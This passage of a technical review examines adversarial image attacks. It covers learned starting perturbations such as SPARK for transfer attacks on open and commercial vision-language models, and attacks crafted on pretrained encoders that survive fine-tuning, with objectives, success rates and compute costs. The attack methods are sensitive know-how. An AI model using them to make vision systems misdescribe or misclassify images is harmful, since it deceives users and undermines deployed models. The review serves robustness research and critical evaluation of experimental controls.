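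Shahgir and colleagues trained SPARK on 50,400 image pairs from 800 ImageNet classes and kept the other 200 classes for testing. They also tested on ObjectNet, a separate set of photographs, leaving out the classes used in training. Each test set had 1,000 pairs. Six open vision-language models described the perturbed images, and a language model scored how well each description matched the target's, with 0.5 as the threshold for success. Every attack took 300 steps on the same three encoders SPARK had used.

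| Attack | Known classes, random start | Known classes, SPARK | Unseen classes, random start | Unseen classes, SPARK | ObjectNet, random start | ObjectNet, SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAttack-v2 | 50.5% | 65.8% | 49.7% | 64.5% | 30.7% | 45.4% |
| MPCAttack | 48.5% | 59.9% | 44.7% | 57.8% | 31.6% | 40.9% |
| PRAFAttack | 61.6% | 69.0% | 58.8% | 66.6% | 43.0% | 52.0% |

The gains on known classes are 15.3, 11.4 and 7.4 points. Across all 54 combinations of victim, attack and test set, the gain ranges from 4.2 to 19.0 points. The gains on unseen classes are about as large as those on known classes, so memory of the training classes can't explain the improvement.

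SPARK's success rate as a standalone attack fell much more on unfamiliar images. With no gradient steps, it succeeded on 53.4% of pairs from known classes, 40.8% from unseen classes and 19.9% from ObjectNet. Yet the improvement it gave PRAFAttack rose slightly, from 7.4 to 7.8 and then 9.0 points. A perturbation that usually fails on its own can still be a good starting point, so it may be misleading to judge a start by how well it works as a universal or standalone attack, even though that is often the easiest test to run.

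The larger gains for MAttack-v2 and MPCAttack may also come from PRAFAttack's loss, which SPARK was trained on and which produces stronger attacks than their own losses. When Shahgir and colleagues trained SPARK with MPCAttack's loss instead, its standalone success fell from 53.4% to 41.6%. Starting MPCAttack from SPARK therefore adds the benefit of a better loss to that of learning, and a few steps of PRAFAttack on the same pair might have had the same effect. PRAFAttack itself uses the same loss as SPARK, so its gain of 7.4 points is the cleanest estimate of what the learned start contributes.

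### Whether more steps close the gap

SPARK saves a lot of steps. PRAFAttack succeeded on 63.4% of known-class pairs after 50 steps from SPARK's start, compared with 61.6% after 300 steps from noise. If SPARK only saved steps, an attacker could get the same result from noise by running more of them.

In the longest runs, which had 600 steps, PRAFAttack reached 70.2% from SPARK and 66.8% from noise. Shahgir and colleagues conclude that starting from SPARK does more than speed up the attack early on. But the gap shrank from 7.4 points at 300 steps to 3.4 at 600. The table below averages all three test sets and includes a version of SPARK trained for a budget of 8.

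| Budget | Steps | Random start | SPARK | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 300 | 54.4% | 62.5% | 8.1 |
| 16 | 600 | 61.0% | 64.1% | 3.1 |
| 8 | 300 | 20.4% | 23.3% | 2.9 |
| 8 | 600 | 23.4% | 24.6% | 1.2 |

With the larger budget, 600 steps from noise still did slightly worse than 300 steps from SPARK. With the smaller budget, the two did equally well, so the learned start helped about as much as doubling the number of steps. At 600 steps and a budget of 16, the difference in success rate between the two starts remained statistically significant for four of the six victim models after correction for multiple tests.

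These figures fit the linear theory's prediction that a random start catches up, though it takes hundreds of steps here instead of about ten in the invented example. They don't rule out a small permanent advantage for the learned start. PRAFAttack keeps improving beyond 1,000 steps, so a comparison at that length would be informative.

A learned start also depends on the perturbation budget it was trained for. Scaling or clipping SPARK's perturbations from 16 down to 8 gave a standalone success rate of at most 5.3%, compared with 22.1% for a generator trained at 8. An attacker who wants less visible changes therefore has to retrain the generator.

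### Results on frontier models

To attack commercial models, Shahgir and colleagues used a stronger version of PRAFAttack with five encoders, but kept the generator they had trained on three encoders. They ran 300 steps from each start, learned or random. The figures combine results from the three test sets.

| Victim | Random start | SPARK | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26.2% | 30.6% | 4.3 |
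| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.9% | 63.9% | 4.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 44.6% | 6.1 |

All three gains from learned starts are statistically significant, but the attack itself accounts for most of the effect. Attacks that started from random noise already made Claude Opus 5.5 describe the wrong image in most cases. The gains also varied, and the gain for GPT-6.1 Sol on ObjectNet was only 0.9 points.

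The size of the gain depends somewhat on the judge. With a more lenient judge, the five-encoder attack's gain on the six open models fell from 3.7 to 2.9 points on known classes and from 5.9 to 4.4 on ObjectNet, because the judge counted more of the random-start attacks as successes. The gain in average similarity score hardly changed.

### How many attacks repay the training

Learning a start costs computation once, and every later attack recovers a little of it. Let $C_{\text{offline}}$ be the cost of learning, $C_{\text{random}}$ the cost of an attack from an uninformed start, $C_{\text{learned}}$ the cost of an equally successful attack from the learned start, and $c$ the cost of producing that start for a new image. After $N$ attacks the attacker has saved $N(C_{\text{random}}-C_{\text{learned}}-c)$. Setting this equal to the offline cost gives the break-even number:

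$$N=\frac{C_{\text{offline}}}{C_{\text{random}}-C_{\text{learned}}-c}$$

Shahgir and colleagues report that training SPARK took 13.1 million TFLOPs (trillions of arithmetic operations). With five encoders, 300 attack steps without SPARK use 893.3 TFLOPs. Starting from SPARK, 100 steps do about as well and use 297.8 TFLOPs, plus 0.37 to generate the start. This saves about 595 TFLOPs per attack, so the total saving equals the compute used for training after roughly 22,000 images.

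With three encoders, the attack takes far less compute, so there is less to save. A 300-step attack takes 57.0 TFLOPs, while a 50-step attack started from SPARK matches it with 9.5. The saving is about 47 TFLOPs, which raises the break-even number to around 278,000 images. That number is a slight overestimate because the 50-step attack did a little better than the 300-step one.

Lu and colleagues' single start takes much less compute to learn: 2,000 draws of five passes each, or 10,000 passes in total. If an attack needs 50 passes from the learned start instead of 300 from zero, the attacker saves 250 passes per target and makes up the 10,000 after 40 targets. This assumes that new targets benefit as much as those in the training pool.

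The number also depends on the success rate the attacker wants. If an attack from noise can't reach that rate with any number of steps, there is no equally successful attack to compare, and the benefit of the learned start is a higher success rate rather than less computation. The formula also assumes the attacker does the learning. Shahgir and colleagues have published SPARK's weights, so anyone attacking with the same budget can save computation from the first image.

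### What a fair control requires

A comparison should at least give learned and random starts the same number of attack steps, and all of these studies do so in some form. This shows whether a learned start helps an attacker who already has one. Testing whether the start was worth learning requires equal total computation, with the computation used to learn it divided among the attacks that use it. For SPARK, dividing that computation among the 3,000 test pairs would be enough for about 77 more 300-step attacks from noise on each pair.

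The obvious way to use that computation is to run several random restarts. Restarts may help less in a transfer attack than in the white-box experiments of Mosbach and colleagues, because the attacker can't see which attempt works best on the victim and has to choose by the loss on the surrogate. That loss doesn't reliably predict success on the victim. A version of SPARK with separate weights for each of its four applications reached a lower loss on the surrogates than the standard version, but succeeded less often on the victims (50.8% compared with 53.4%).

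Experiments should also test starting from a plain universal perturbation, computed from the same images and with the same amount of compute as the learned start. For targeted attacks, a simple equivalent is to start from a finished perturbation for a different target, much as Mopuri and Garg started from another network's perturbation.

| Study | Uninformed baseline | Equal steps | Equal total computation | Several random restarts | Plain universal perturbation as a start |
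|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Meta Adversarial Perturbations* | Zero start | Yes, one step | No | No | No, only as a finished attack |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gradient descent without learning | Yes | No | No | No, only as a finished attack |
| Lu and colleagues | Zero start | Yes, at four lengths | Can be estimated from their settings | No | No |
| Shahgir and colleagues | Random start | Yes, up to 600 | Only for attackers past the break-even number | No | No |

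No study meets all four conditions, and the ablation by Xia and colleagues meets only the first. The evidence is strongest that learned starts save steps, since every experiment that varies the number of steps finds a saving. There is weaker evidence that they produce a lasting gain in success, and almost no evidence on whether meta-learning beats simpler ways of preparing a start.

Even with a perfect control, attacks on these victims would not test whether weaknesses survive fine-tuning. The commercial models' developers don't disclose which encoders they started from, and the studies chose their open victims for variety, not for descent from a surrogate. The pair that comes closest is InternVL3-1B, whose vision encoder is used in the five-encoder attack, and InternVL3.5 8B, a victim that is a later model from the same family. Moving from three encoders to five raised the success of random-start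 attacks on InternVL3.5 8B by 14.9 points, more than on any of the other five victims, whose average rise was 10.0 points. Shared weaknesses would produce a larger rise like this, but the move to five also changed other encoders, and success on Gemma 4 12B, from a different developer, rose by 13.0 points.

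## Attacks made on a pretrained encoder and tested on fine-tuned vision models

Researchers who attack fine-tuned vision models usually compute a perturbation on the public encoder and use it as the finished attack. Their experiments therefore test whether an encoder's weaknesses survive fine-tuning, but not whether a perturbation built on those weaknesses is a better starting point than noise.

Attacks made on a pretrained encoder often succeed against models fine-tuned from it. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that even a simple attack on the encoder's features is often nearly as effective as a white-box attack on the fine-tuned model. But attacks also transfer between unrelated networks, so a high success rate doesn't prove that the fine-tuned model inherited its weakness from the encoder.

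### Victims with and without shared weights

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) varied how the victim was related to the surrogate in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*. In one experiment, the surrogate was a five-layer network that classified MNIST digits, and the victim classified digits from USPS, another handwritten-digit dataset. The attack took a single gradient step from the clean image, with a budget equivalent to 16 brightness levels out of 255.

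| Relationship between surrogate and victim | Victim's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Trained independently | Over 80% |
| Both fine-tuned from a third model | 70.59% |
| Victim fine-tuned from the surrogate | 17.53% |

Under attack, the victim fine-tuned from the surrogate was at least 62 percentage points less accurate than the independent one. General fragility is unlikely to explain this gap, because fine-tuning otherwise made models more robust. In white-box attacks with the same budget, an MNIST model fine-tuned from an SVHN (photographed house numbers) model kept 84.96% accuracy, compared with 50.86% for an MNIST model trained from scratch.

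The attacker benefited much less when its model and the victim were both fine-tuned from the same pretrained model than when the victim was fine-tuned directly from the attacker's model. In one other digit task, sharing a pretrained model didn't help at all, as measured by comparing the victim's accuracy under the transferred attack with its accuracy under a white-box attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model, trained on MNIST, was too different from the two models fine-tuned from it, which classify digits on coloured backgrounds.

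The transferred attack on the directly descended USPS model did more damage than a white-box attack on the same model. This is possible because both attacks took only one step, and Tramèr and colleagues had already shown that the gradient at the clean image can point in a poor direction. The parent model's gradient apparently gave a better direction than the USPS model's own. This weakly suggests that a pretrained model could help an attack start well, but a white-box attack with more steps might have closed the gap.

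The experiment's setup also made weaknesses more likely to carry over. Both models sorted images into the same ten classes, and the victim started with the surrogate's output layer as well as its features. It was then fine-tuned on only 74 images, which limited how much these could change.

### Attacking the layers that change least

Most attackers don't know the victim's classes, so they need a weakness that survives a change of task. In *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, Ban and Dong (2022) looked for one in the layers nearest the input. They compared the weights of two ResNets and a vision transformer before and after fine-tuning, and found that layers closer to the output changed more. They attribute this to early layers detecting edges and textures, which all photographs share, while later layers represent content more specific to the task.

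The measurement somewhat overstates the pattern for the ResNets. Ban and Dong use the Frobenius norm of the change, which is the square root of the summed squared changes, so it grows with the number of weights. A standard ResNet50 has 9,408 weights in its first convolution and about 2.4 million in some of its last ones. If every weight changed by the same amount, the norm would be about 16 times larger in those last layers. The transformer's blocks are all the same size, so comparisons between them don't have this problem.

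To exploit the stable layers, Ban and Dong compute a universal perturbation that makes the output of layer $k$ as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\|g_k(x+\delta)\|^2\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Here $g_k(x)$ is the layer's output for image $x$, and $k=1$ by default. Mopuri and Garg had also raised activations, but in all convolutional layers at once and without images. If the layer is linear with matrix $W$, the part of the objective that depends only on the perturbation $\delta$ is $\|W\delta\|^2$. Maximising it under a per-pixel limit gives a top singular vector much like those of Khrulkov and Oseledets.

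A stronger version of the attack also raises the layer's response to images of pure Gaussian noise with randomly varied mean and spread. This is meant to stop the perturbation from relying on ImageNet's typical brightness and contrast, which the victim's images may not share.

Ban and Dong computed the perturbations on ImageNet images and tested them on models fine-tuned for ten datasets: cars, pets, food, textures, aircraft, birds, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. The perturbations could change each pixel value by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of 256 levels. The table shows average error rates under attack. SimCLRv2 is a pretraining method that trains a network to give altered copies of one image similar features, and MAE trains a network to reconstruct hidden parts of an image.

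| Encoder | First-layer attack | With noise images added | Best rival universal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101, SimCLRv2 | 66.9% | 72.2% | 59.3% |
| ResNet50, SimCLRv2 | 71.2% | 77.8% | 69.3% |
| Vision transformer, MAE | 94.0% | 95.3% | 77.7% |

The 71.2% is the mean of the ten rates printed for ResNet50. The paper gives the average as 66.9%, probably copied by mistake from ResNet101, which has the same average.

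The error rates behind these averages vary widely between datasets. With noise images added, the attack on ResNet101 produced error rates of only 11.4% on SVHN and 14.6% on CIFAR-10. A rival universal attack that uses momentum reached 61.7% on CIFAR-10, so the victim did have a transferable weakness that the first-layer attack did not exploit. Ban and Dong tested each perturbation after 1,000, 5,000, 30,000 and 60,000 iterations and reported the best result. An attacker who can't observe the victim couldn't tell which result was best, so the reported rates may be somewhat higher than such an attacker would achieve.

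Ban and Dong then split each network into five blocks and attacked one at a time. On the fine-tuned models, the attack worked better the closer the block was to the input. On ImageNet, the pretraining data, the middle blocks were the best targets. So the most damaging weaknesses before fine-tuning were not the ones that transferred best. But the two tests used different images as well as different weights, so fine-tuning may not account for the whole difference.

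### A generator trained without labels

*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker has only the encoder and some unrelated, unlabeled images, without access to the pretraining data or the victim's data. The attack, AdvEncoder, trains a generator network that takes a fixed list of random numbers and outputs one universal perturbation with a budget of 10. An alternative version replaces 3% of the image with a visible patch.

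The training objective has three terms. A contrastive loss makes the features of a perturbed image less like those of its clean version and more like those of other images. A second term increases the change in the image's high-frequency content (fine texture), because image classifiers rely heavily on texture. The third term keeps the perturbation small.

The texture term makes it harder to attribute the results to weaknesses inherited from the encoder. If the filter that extracts high frequencies is linear, a given perturbation changes its output by the same amount for every image, and the calculation doesn't involve the encoder. The term therefore favours large, fine-grained noise whatever encoder the attacker has. It also has five times the weight of the contrastive loss.

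Zhou and colleagues attacked ResNet18 encoders from 14 pretraining methods. The perturbation's average success rate ranged from 61.0% to 88.4% on encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, and from 66.9% to 83.0% on those pretrained on ImageNet. But the attacked models appear to be linear heads on frozen encoders, so these experiments are a weak test of whether the weaknesses survive fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues also fully fine-tuned encoders pretrained with one of the methods, MoCo v2+, and report that the attack still worked well.

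They also compared AdvEncoder with Ban and Dong's first-layer attack on six ImageNet encoders, using CIFAR-10 images to compute the perturbations and STL-10 as the downstream task. AdvEncoder averaged 56.3%, against 40.0% for the first-layer attack with added noise images and 48.8% for Mopuri and Garg's method. The first-layer attack did worse than in its original tests, perhaps because its perturbations were no longer computed from the pretraining images.

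These success rates aren't directly comparable with Ban and Dong's error rates. They probably measure the share of predictions that changed. They can't be total error rates, because the victim models misclassified about 35% of clean STL-10 images, yet one rival attack had a success rate of only 6.8% on one encoder.

### Choosing the layer for each image

Zheng and colleagues let the perturbation differ from image to image. They argue that the best layer to attack depends on how the encoder was pretrained. A vision transformer represents an image as a list of tokens, typically one summary token and one for each patch. Their Downstream Transfer Attack minimises the cosine similarity between each clean token and its perturbed counterpart at the chosen layer, averaged over all tokens.

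The attack first takes three steps against layer 1. If the average similarity falls below 0.25, it stops. Otherwise it starts again and attacks every layer from a third of the way through the network to the end. It then ranks those layers by how far their similarity fell and makes a final attack on the four lowest.

Suppose attacking layer 1 of a 12-layer encoder reduces the similarity only to 0.6. The algorithm then attacks layers 4 to 12 together. If layers 7, 8, 9 and 10 end with the lowest similarities, the final perturbation targets only those four.

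Each stage starts from uniform noise, which has little chance to influence the result because the attack's steps are large. Each pixel can change by up to 10 levels in either direction. The attack on layer 1 takes three steps of about 13 levels, so a pixel can cross that whole range in two. Later attacks take 20 steps of about 5 levels, so a pixel can cross it in four. Zheng and colleagues also ran Ban and Dong's universal attack on the same encoders, but didn't try starting their own attack from its output.

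The layers most vulnerable to attack differed between three 12-layer ViT-Base encoders. They were layers 1 to 3 for MAE and layers 7 to 9 for DINO, which trains without labels. For AugReg, which trains on labelled images, they were layers 11 and 12. Ban and Dong's rule that earlier layers are better targets therefore held only for MAE.

The table gives average error rates on the ten datasets that Ban and Dong used. The error rates without an attack come from the clean accuracies that Zheng and colleagues report. The layer-8 attack is NRDM, an older per-image method that maximises the distance between features at a single layer.

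| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | No attack | First-layer universal attack | Layer-8 attack | Downstream Transfer Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | Full | 17.6% | 94.7% | 71.4% | 94.8% |
| MAE | LoRA | 13.7% | 95.4% | 73.0% | 95.6% |
| MAE | AdaptFormer | 14.9% | 95.0% | 90.4% | 94.9% |
| DINO | Full | 11.7% | 23.0% | 82.5% | 88.1% |
| DINO | LoRA | 13.1% | 48.7% | 91.4% | 94.3% |
| DINO | AdaptFormer | 15.3% | 56.7% | 94.6% | 95.9% |
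| AugReg | Full | 13.4% | 34.4% | 93.6% | 96.4% |
| AugReg | LoRA | 15.8% | 45.6% | 93.0% | 95.8% |
| AugReg | AdaptFormer | 18.1% | 47.8% | 92.6% | 95.2% |

A layer that fine-tuning hardly changes can still be a poor target. The universal attack on layer 1 did poorly against DINO and AugReg even when fine-tuning left the original weights in place, so fine-tuning can't be the main reason it failed, and the first layers of those encoders were probably never very vulnerable. By contrast, the layer-8 attack on AugReg still caused 93.6% errors after full fine-tuning. Under the linear theory, for an attack to survive fine-tuning, the perturbation's original effect must be large and the change to the encoder small.

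Larger models may be harder to attack. In a smaller test on fully fine-tuned AugReg encoders, the Downstream Transfer Attack averaged 93.1% on ViT-Small and 75.3% on ViT-Large. But the ViT-Base results in that test don't match those in the main experiment, so the trend is uncertain.

### Full and parameter-efficient fine-tuning

Zheng and colleagues conclude that LoRA and adapters leave models more vulnerable to these attacks than full fine-tuning does. Under their own attack, error rates averaged 93.1% after full fine-tuning, 95.2% after LoRA and 95.3% after AdaptFormer. These averages are weak evidence for this conclusion because all three are close to the roughly 96% error rate of random guessing on these ten datasets, which left the attack little room to do more damage.

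Differences between fine-tuning methods can show more clearly under the weaker attacks. Against DINO, the universal attack raised the ordinary error rate by about 11 percentage points after full fine-tuning, 36 after LoRA and 41 after AdaptFormer. Against AugReg, the increases were 21, 30 and 30 points, respectively. The layer-8 attack produced the same order for DINO and MAE, but not for AugReg. On balance, the results support the conclusion that these attacks do less damage after full fine-tuning than after LoRA or AdaptFormer, most strongly for DINO.

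SVHN gives the clearest example. These are the error rates for victims that started from the DINO encoder:

| Attack on SVHN | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| First-layer universal attack | 5.4% | 87.4% | 85.3% |
| Layer-8 attack | 13.7% | 62.6% | 85.2% |
| Downstream Transfer Attack | 37.1% | 78.0% | 90.3% |

All three attacks used the same pretrained encoder, and the three victim models were about equally accurate on clean images. Full fine-tuning removed most of the weakness that LoRA and AdaptFormer preserved. This is good indirect evidence that fine-tuned models can inherit weaknesses from the encoder, although the LoRA and AdaptFormer victims might also be more fragile in general. White-box attacks on all three victims, or attacks from an unrelated encoder, would help distinguish these explanations.

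The LoRA result is compatible with Shuttleworth and colleagues' finding that low-rank updates add new directions, called intruder dimensions, to language models, because adding these directions doesn't necessarily erase the old ones.

Zheng and colleagues also compared the pretrained and fine-tuned models' features at layer 8. The features were more alike on adversarial images than on clean ones, and most alike after fine-tuning with LoRA or AdaptFormer. The perturbation thus pushed both models' features in similar directions, which is more direct evidence than an error rate that the weakness survived fine-tuning.

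The victim chooses how much of the encoder to change during fine-tuning, and *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) builds a defence into that stage.

### Forcing a chosen label

Causing a particular wrong answer is harder, because the encoder has no labels and the attacker doesn't know the victim model's. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a picture as the target instead of a label. To make a victim model label other images as spiders, the attacker chooses a photograph of a spider and perturbs those images until the encoder gives them nearly the same features as the photograph.

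A generator network $G$ produces a separate perturbation for each image $x$. Its loss is

$$2\,\|g(x+G(x))-g(x_t)\|_2+\|G(x)\|_2$$

where $g$ is the encoder and $x_t$ the target picture. If the features match exactly and the victim uses a frozen encoder, every possible head must give both images the same label. An untargeted attack has no such guarantee.

Lei and colleagues tested ten ResNet18 encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10. They used CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Animals-10 both as sources of the attacker's images and as downstream tasks. When the encoders were frozen, the average rate of forcing the chosen label ranged from 60.8% to 100% across the nine combinations of datasets.

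Replacing the generator with a single perturbation for all images reduced the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 34.9% on CIFAR-10, 76.1% on STL-10 and 9.1% on Animals-10. A single perturbation is often enough to cause errors, but moving many images to the same features seems to require a separate perturbation for each.

Making the victim model misclassify an image was also easier than making it output a label the attacker chose. In one test, the attacker used CIFAR-10 images and the victim classified Animals-10 with a frozen MoCo v2+ encoder. The victim misclassified about 86% of the perturbed images but gave 27% of them the chosen label.

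Lei and colleagues repeated the attack on six encoders they had fine-tuned along with a head for STL-10. The table shows how often the attack forced the chosen label on the same six encoders. It lists ReSSL separately because it was the only encoder for which fine-tuning made much difference.

| Attacker's images | Six encoders, frozen | Six encoders, fine-tuned | ReSSL, frozen | ReSSL, fine-tuned |
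|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.8% | 94.7% | 98.9% | 70.7% |
| STL-10 | 100% | 97.5% | 100% | 85.0% |
| Animals-10 | 100% | 99.4% | 100% | 97.1% |

Control over the label therefore survived almost completely in five encoders and partly in the sixth. But the test conditions made survival likely. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 share nine of their ten classes, so the new task was close to the pretraining data. The six encoders had also been among the easiest to attack when frozen. With CIFAR-10 images, the attack had succeeded on STL-10 at least 98.9% of the time against each of them, compared with about 74% for W-MSE and 73% for MoCo v3, both of which were left out of the fine-tuning test. Lei and colleagues say the attack survived because fine-tuning changed the encoder's weights only slightly, but they didn't measure the change.

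Lei and colleagues clip the perturbation to a budget but don't state its size. When they removed the part of the loss that keeps perturbations small, the images became visibly different from the originals, which suggests that the budget is fairly loose. Their success rates therefore can't be compared with those of attacks limited to 10 levels. They also report only chosen-label rates for the fine-tuned encoders, so it's unclear whether a chosen label survives fine-tuning as well as an arbitrary error does.

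### Similar and dissimilar tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested how task similarity affects attack transfer. They trained one source model on USPS and another on SVHN, using 5,000 images each, then fine-tuned a victim model from each on 600 MNIST images. Attacks transferred better from the USPS model to its victim, and USPS's handwritten digits look more like MNIST's than SVHN's do. The USPS-based victim was also more robust to white-box attacks, so greater overall fragility doesn't explain the better transfer.

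The other studies compare tasks less cleanly because their datasets also differ in the number of classes and training images. The DINO results on SVHN fit the idea that a dissimilar task erases more of the weakness, but only for full fine-tuning. The other two pretraining methods fit it less well, since the Downstream Transfer Attack still caused error rates of 84.3% with MAE and 89.9% with AugReg after full fine-tuning on SVHN. Ban and Dong's ResNet results are also inconsistent. Their strongest attack caused an error rate of 11.4% on SVHN with ResNet101 and 95.3% with ResNet50.

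If the encoder stays frozen, using it for a task unlike its pretraining data does not clearly protect against attack. AdvEncoder averaged about 85% success on German traffic signs and 53% on STL-10 when the encoders were pretrained on CIFAR-10 and attacked with CIFAR-10 images, although STL-10 is much closer to the pretraining data. The traffic-sign task has 43 classes rather than ten, so small changes in the features may more easily change the prediction. Xia and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they attacked Segment Anything variants, whose encoders had changed. Their attacks moved the victim's features much less on CT scans and shadows than on camouflaged objects.

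Weaknesses can also survive fine-tuning for object detection and segmentation. Zheng and colleagues attacked a detector and a segmentation model, both fine-tuned from an MAE encoder. Their attack, which is computed for each image, lowered the detector's mean average precision from 51.5 to 35.6 and the segmentation model's mean intersection over union from 48.1 to 15.5. Ban and Dong's universal perturbation, which is computed without seeing the image in advance, did nearly as much damage, reducing the scores to 35.7 and 17.5.

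### Surrogates that share no weights with the victim

Ban and Dong, like Zheng and colleagues, mainly compare different attacks on the same encoder. These comparisons show which attack works better, but not whether it exploits weaknesses inherited from the encoder or weaknesses common to most image models.

Zhou and colleagues tested perturbations on victim models built from other encoders, including ones with different pretraining data or a different pretraining method, and report that the attack transferred effectively in both cases. Some of AdvEncoder's success therefore doesn't depend on the victim inheriting the attacked encoder's weaknesses, which is expected because its loss directly rewards high-frequency noise.

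Lei and colleagues give figures for a similar test. They trained a generator on each of four encoders and used it to attack other encoders with the same architecture and CIFAR-10 pretraining data but a different pretraining method. All the attacked models classified CIFAR-10 images. The averages below exclude the encoder each generator was trained on.

| Generator trained on | Average success on other encoders | Lowest | Highest |
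|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 80.6% | 19.6% | 99.9% |
| SupCon | 76.2% | 54.5% | 99.3% |
| MoCo v2+ | 79.1% | 42.5% | 99.4% |
| SwAV | 56.4% | 3.6% | 93.3% |

Each generator succeeded on 100% of images against the encoder it was trained on. The four generators averaged about 73% against other encoders, so attacks aimed at a chosen label often transferred even without inheritance. With a loose budget, a perturbed image might contain visible features of the target picture, which any competent model could recognise. The attack would then depend partly on what the encoders learned correctly, and not only on a weakness they share.

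Zhang and colleagues' independently trained victim, by contrast, kept more than 80% accuracy. Different attacks may explain this, but the controls also differed. Zhang and colleagues' surrogate and victim were trained on different sets of digits, while Lei and colleagues' encoders were all trained on the same images. A control with the same architecture and training data is a stricter test of inheritance because it rules out more of the transfer that similar training can explain.

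Zheng and colleagues could have run such a test, since their three encoders had the same architecture and were all pretrained on ImageNet. Testing perturbations computed on DINO against victims fine-tuned from MAE and AugReg would have shown how much of the 90% or more they report requires computing the perturbation on the same encoder the victim was fine-tuned from.

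## A survey of 352 fine-tuned classifiers

The experiments on individual encoders each varied only one or two aspects of fine-tuning. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* covers a much larger set, 352 image classifiers, and measures how much an attacker gains from knowing how the developer fine-tuned the victim model. The classifiers start from 21 public encoders, or backbones, all trained on unlabelled images through tasks such as restoring the colours of a grey photograph or reassembling its shuffled pieces.

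The researchers fine-tuned each backbone on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Oxford Pets (cat and dog breeds) and Oxford Flowers. They trained either all the weights or only a new head on the frozen backbone, and the head had either one layer or three. Four datasets and four techniques make 16 models per backbone, or 336 in total. The researchers don't explain the other 16, but they trained a second set of models from one backbone for a separate test, which would account for them.

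### Proxy models as levels of knowledge

An attacker who knows the backbone can fine-tune their own copy and use it as the surrogate, which the study calls a proxy. The more the attacker knows about the victim's fine-tuning, the more closely the proxy can match it. The study treats each model in turn as the victim and uses the other 15 models from the same backbone as proxies.

If the victim classifies pets with a one-layer head on a frozen backbone, a proxy that differs only in having a three-layer head represents an attacker who knows everything except the head's depth. Another proxy differs only in having all its weights trained, and three differ only in their dataset. The remaining ten differ in two or three of these ways.

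This design gives 5,040 pairs of proxy and victim. The study's total of about 20,000 comparisons counts different types of attack separately, so each pair probably appears about four times.

For each pair, the researchers attack the proxy and record the share of the resulting images that the victim misclassifies. They subtract this transfer rate from the success rate of a white-box attack on the same victim. If the white-box attack causes errors on 90% of images and the proxy attack on 60%, the attacker's incomplete knowledge lowers the success rate by 30 points. The average gap over all pairs with different datasets shows how much the attacker loses by not knowing the dataset. Both rates include images that the victim would have misclassified without any attack, so the subtraction removes most of their effect.

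The study doesn't explain which label the attack uses when the proxy and the target have different classes. For example, a proxy trained on flowers has no label for a cat. This mismatch may partly explain why the attack works less well when the attacker doesn't know the target's dataset.

### Which knowledge mattered

Attacks weakened most when the attacker didn't know whether the victim's developer had trained all the weights or only the head. Not knowing the dataset weakened them less, and not knowing the head's depth weakened them least. The study reports consistent results across datasets and for both targeted and untargeted attacks. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (Arakelyan, 2025), a thesis that includes the study as a chapter, adds that the results held for the other types of attack. The differences appear only in charts, so their ranking is clearer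 than their sizes.

Knowledge of the fine-tuning helped mainly against victims with frozen backbones, where proxy attacks came close to white-box performance. Attacks on fully fine-tuned victims were much weaker, and their success hardly depended on what the attacker knew. This makes sense because an attacker who also freezes the backbone has a frozen victim's exact encoder and lacks only its head, while no proxy has the encoder of a fully fine-tuned victim, even if the attacker follows the same recipe.

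The study does report figures on a related question, what affects the entropy of the victim's output. Entropy is high when a model spreads its predicted probability over many classes and low when it is confident. The F-statistics below compare variation between groups with variation within them. A value near 1 or lower indicates no detectable difference.

| Property | F, clean images | F, adversarial images |
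|---|---|---|
| Victim's trained weights (all or head only) | 0.00 | 1,238.7 |
| Victim's dataset | 2,812.3 | 1,184.1 |
| Victim's head depth | 5.64 | 0.36 |
| Proxy's trained weights (all or head only) | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Proxy's dataset | 8.31 | 5.0 |
| Proxy's head depth | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Training all the weights instead of only the head did not change the victim's entropy on clean images, but changed it a lot under attack. This is good evidence that the choice affects how a victim responds to these attacks. The effect of the victim's dataset is harder to interpret because it also appeared on clean images, perhaps due to the datasets' different numbers of classes.

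F-statistics grow with the number of comparisons, so they aren't effect sizes. If the analysis used about 20,000 comparisons, the choice of which weights to train would explain about 6% of the variation in entropy under attack, and the dataset about 15%. These percentages don't measure whether attacks transfer successfully, since a model can be equally confident in a right and a wrong answer.

A matching proxy may still be useful despite the low values for the proxy. If frozen proxies worked best on frozen victims and fully fine-tuned proxies worked equally well on fully fine-tuned victims, the two kinds of proxy would have the same average and the F-statistic would be close to zero.

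### Differences between backbones and datasets

The study also reports an average transfer rate for each backbone on each dataset. The table below groups similar backbones. SimCLR, SwAV and DeepCluster learn by comparing or grouping images, NPID learns to tell each image from all the others, and PIRL learns features that stay the same when the image is cut up and shuffled. DeiT and XCiT are vision transformers.

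| Pretraining | Backbones | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring colours | 5 | 89.0% | 98.5% | 25.4% | 50.0% |
| Jigsaw puzzles | 6 | 56.0% | 77.2% | 27.1% | 47.7% |
| SimCLR, SwAV, DeepCluster | 5 | 51.0% | 67.4% | 28.5% | 45.1% |
| NPID | 1 | 58.4% | 80.4% | 49.8% | 48.4% |
| PIRL | 1 | 58.8% | 84.1% | 34.0% | 44.1% |
| Predicting rotation | 1 | 47.7% | 72.6% | 37.9% | 45.7% |
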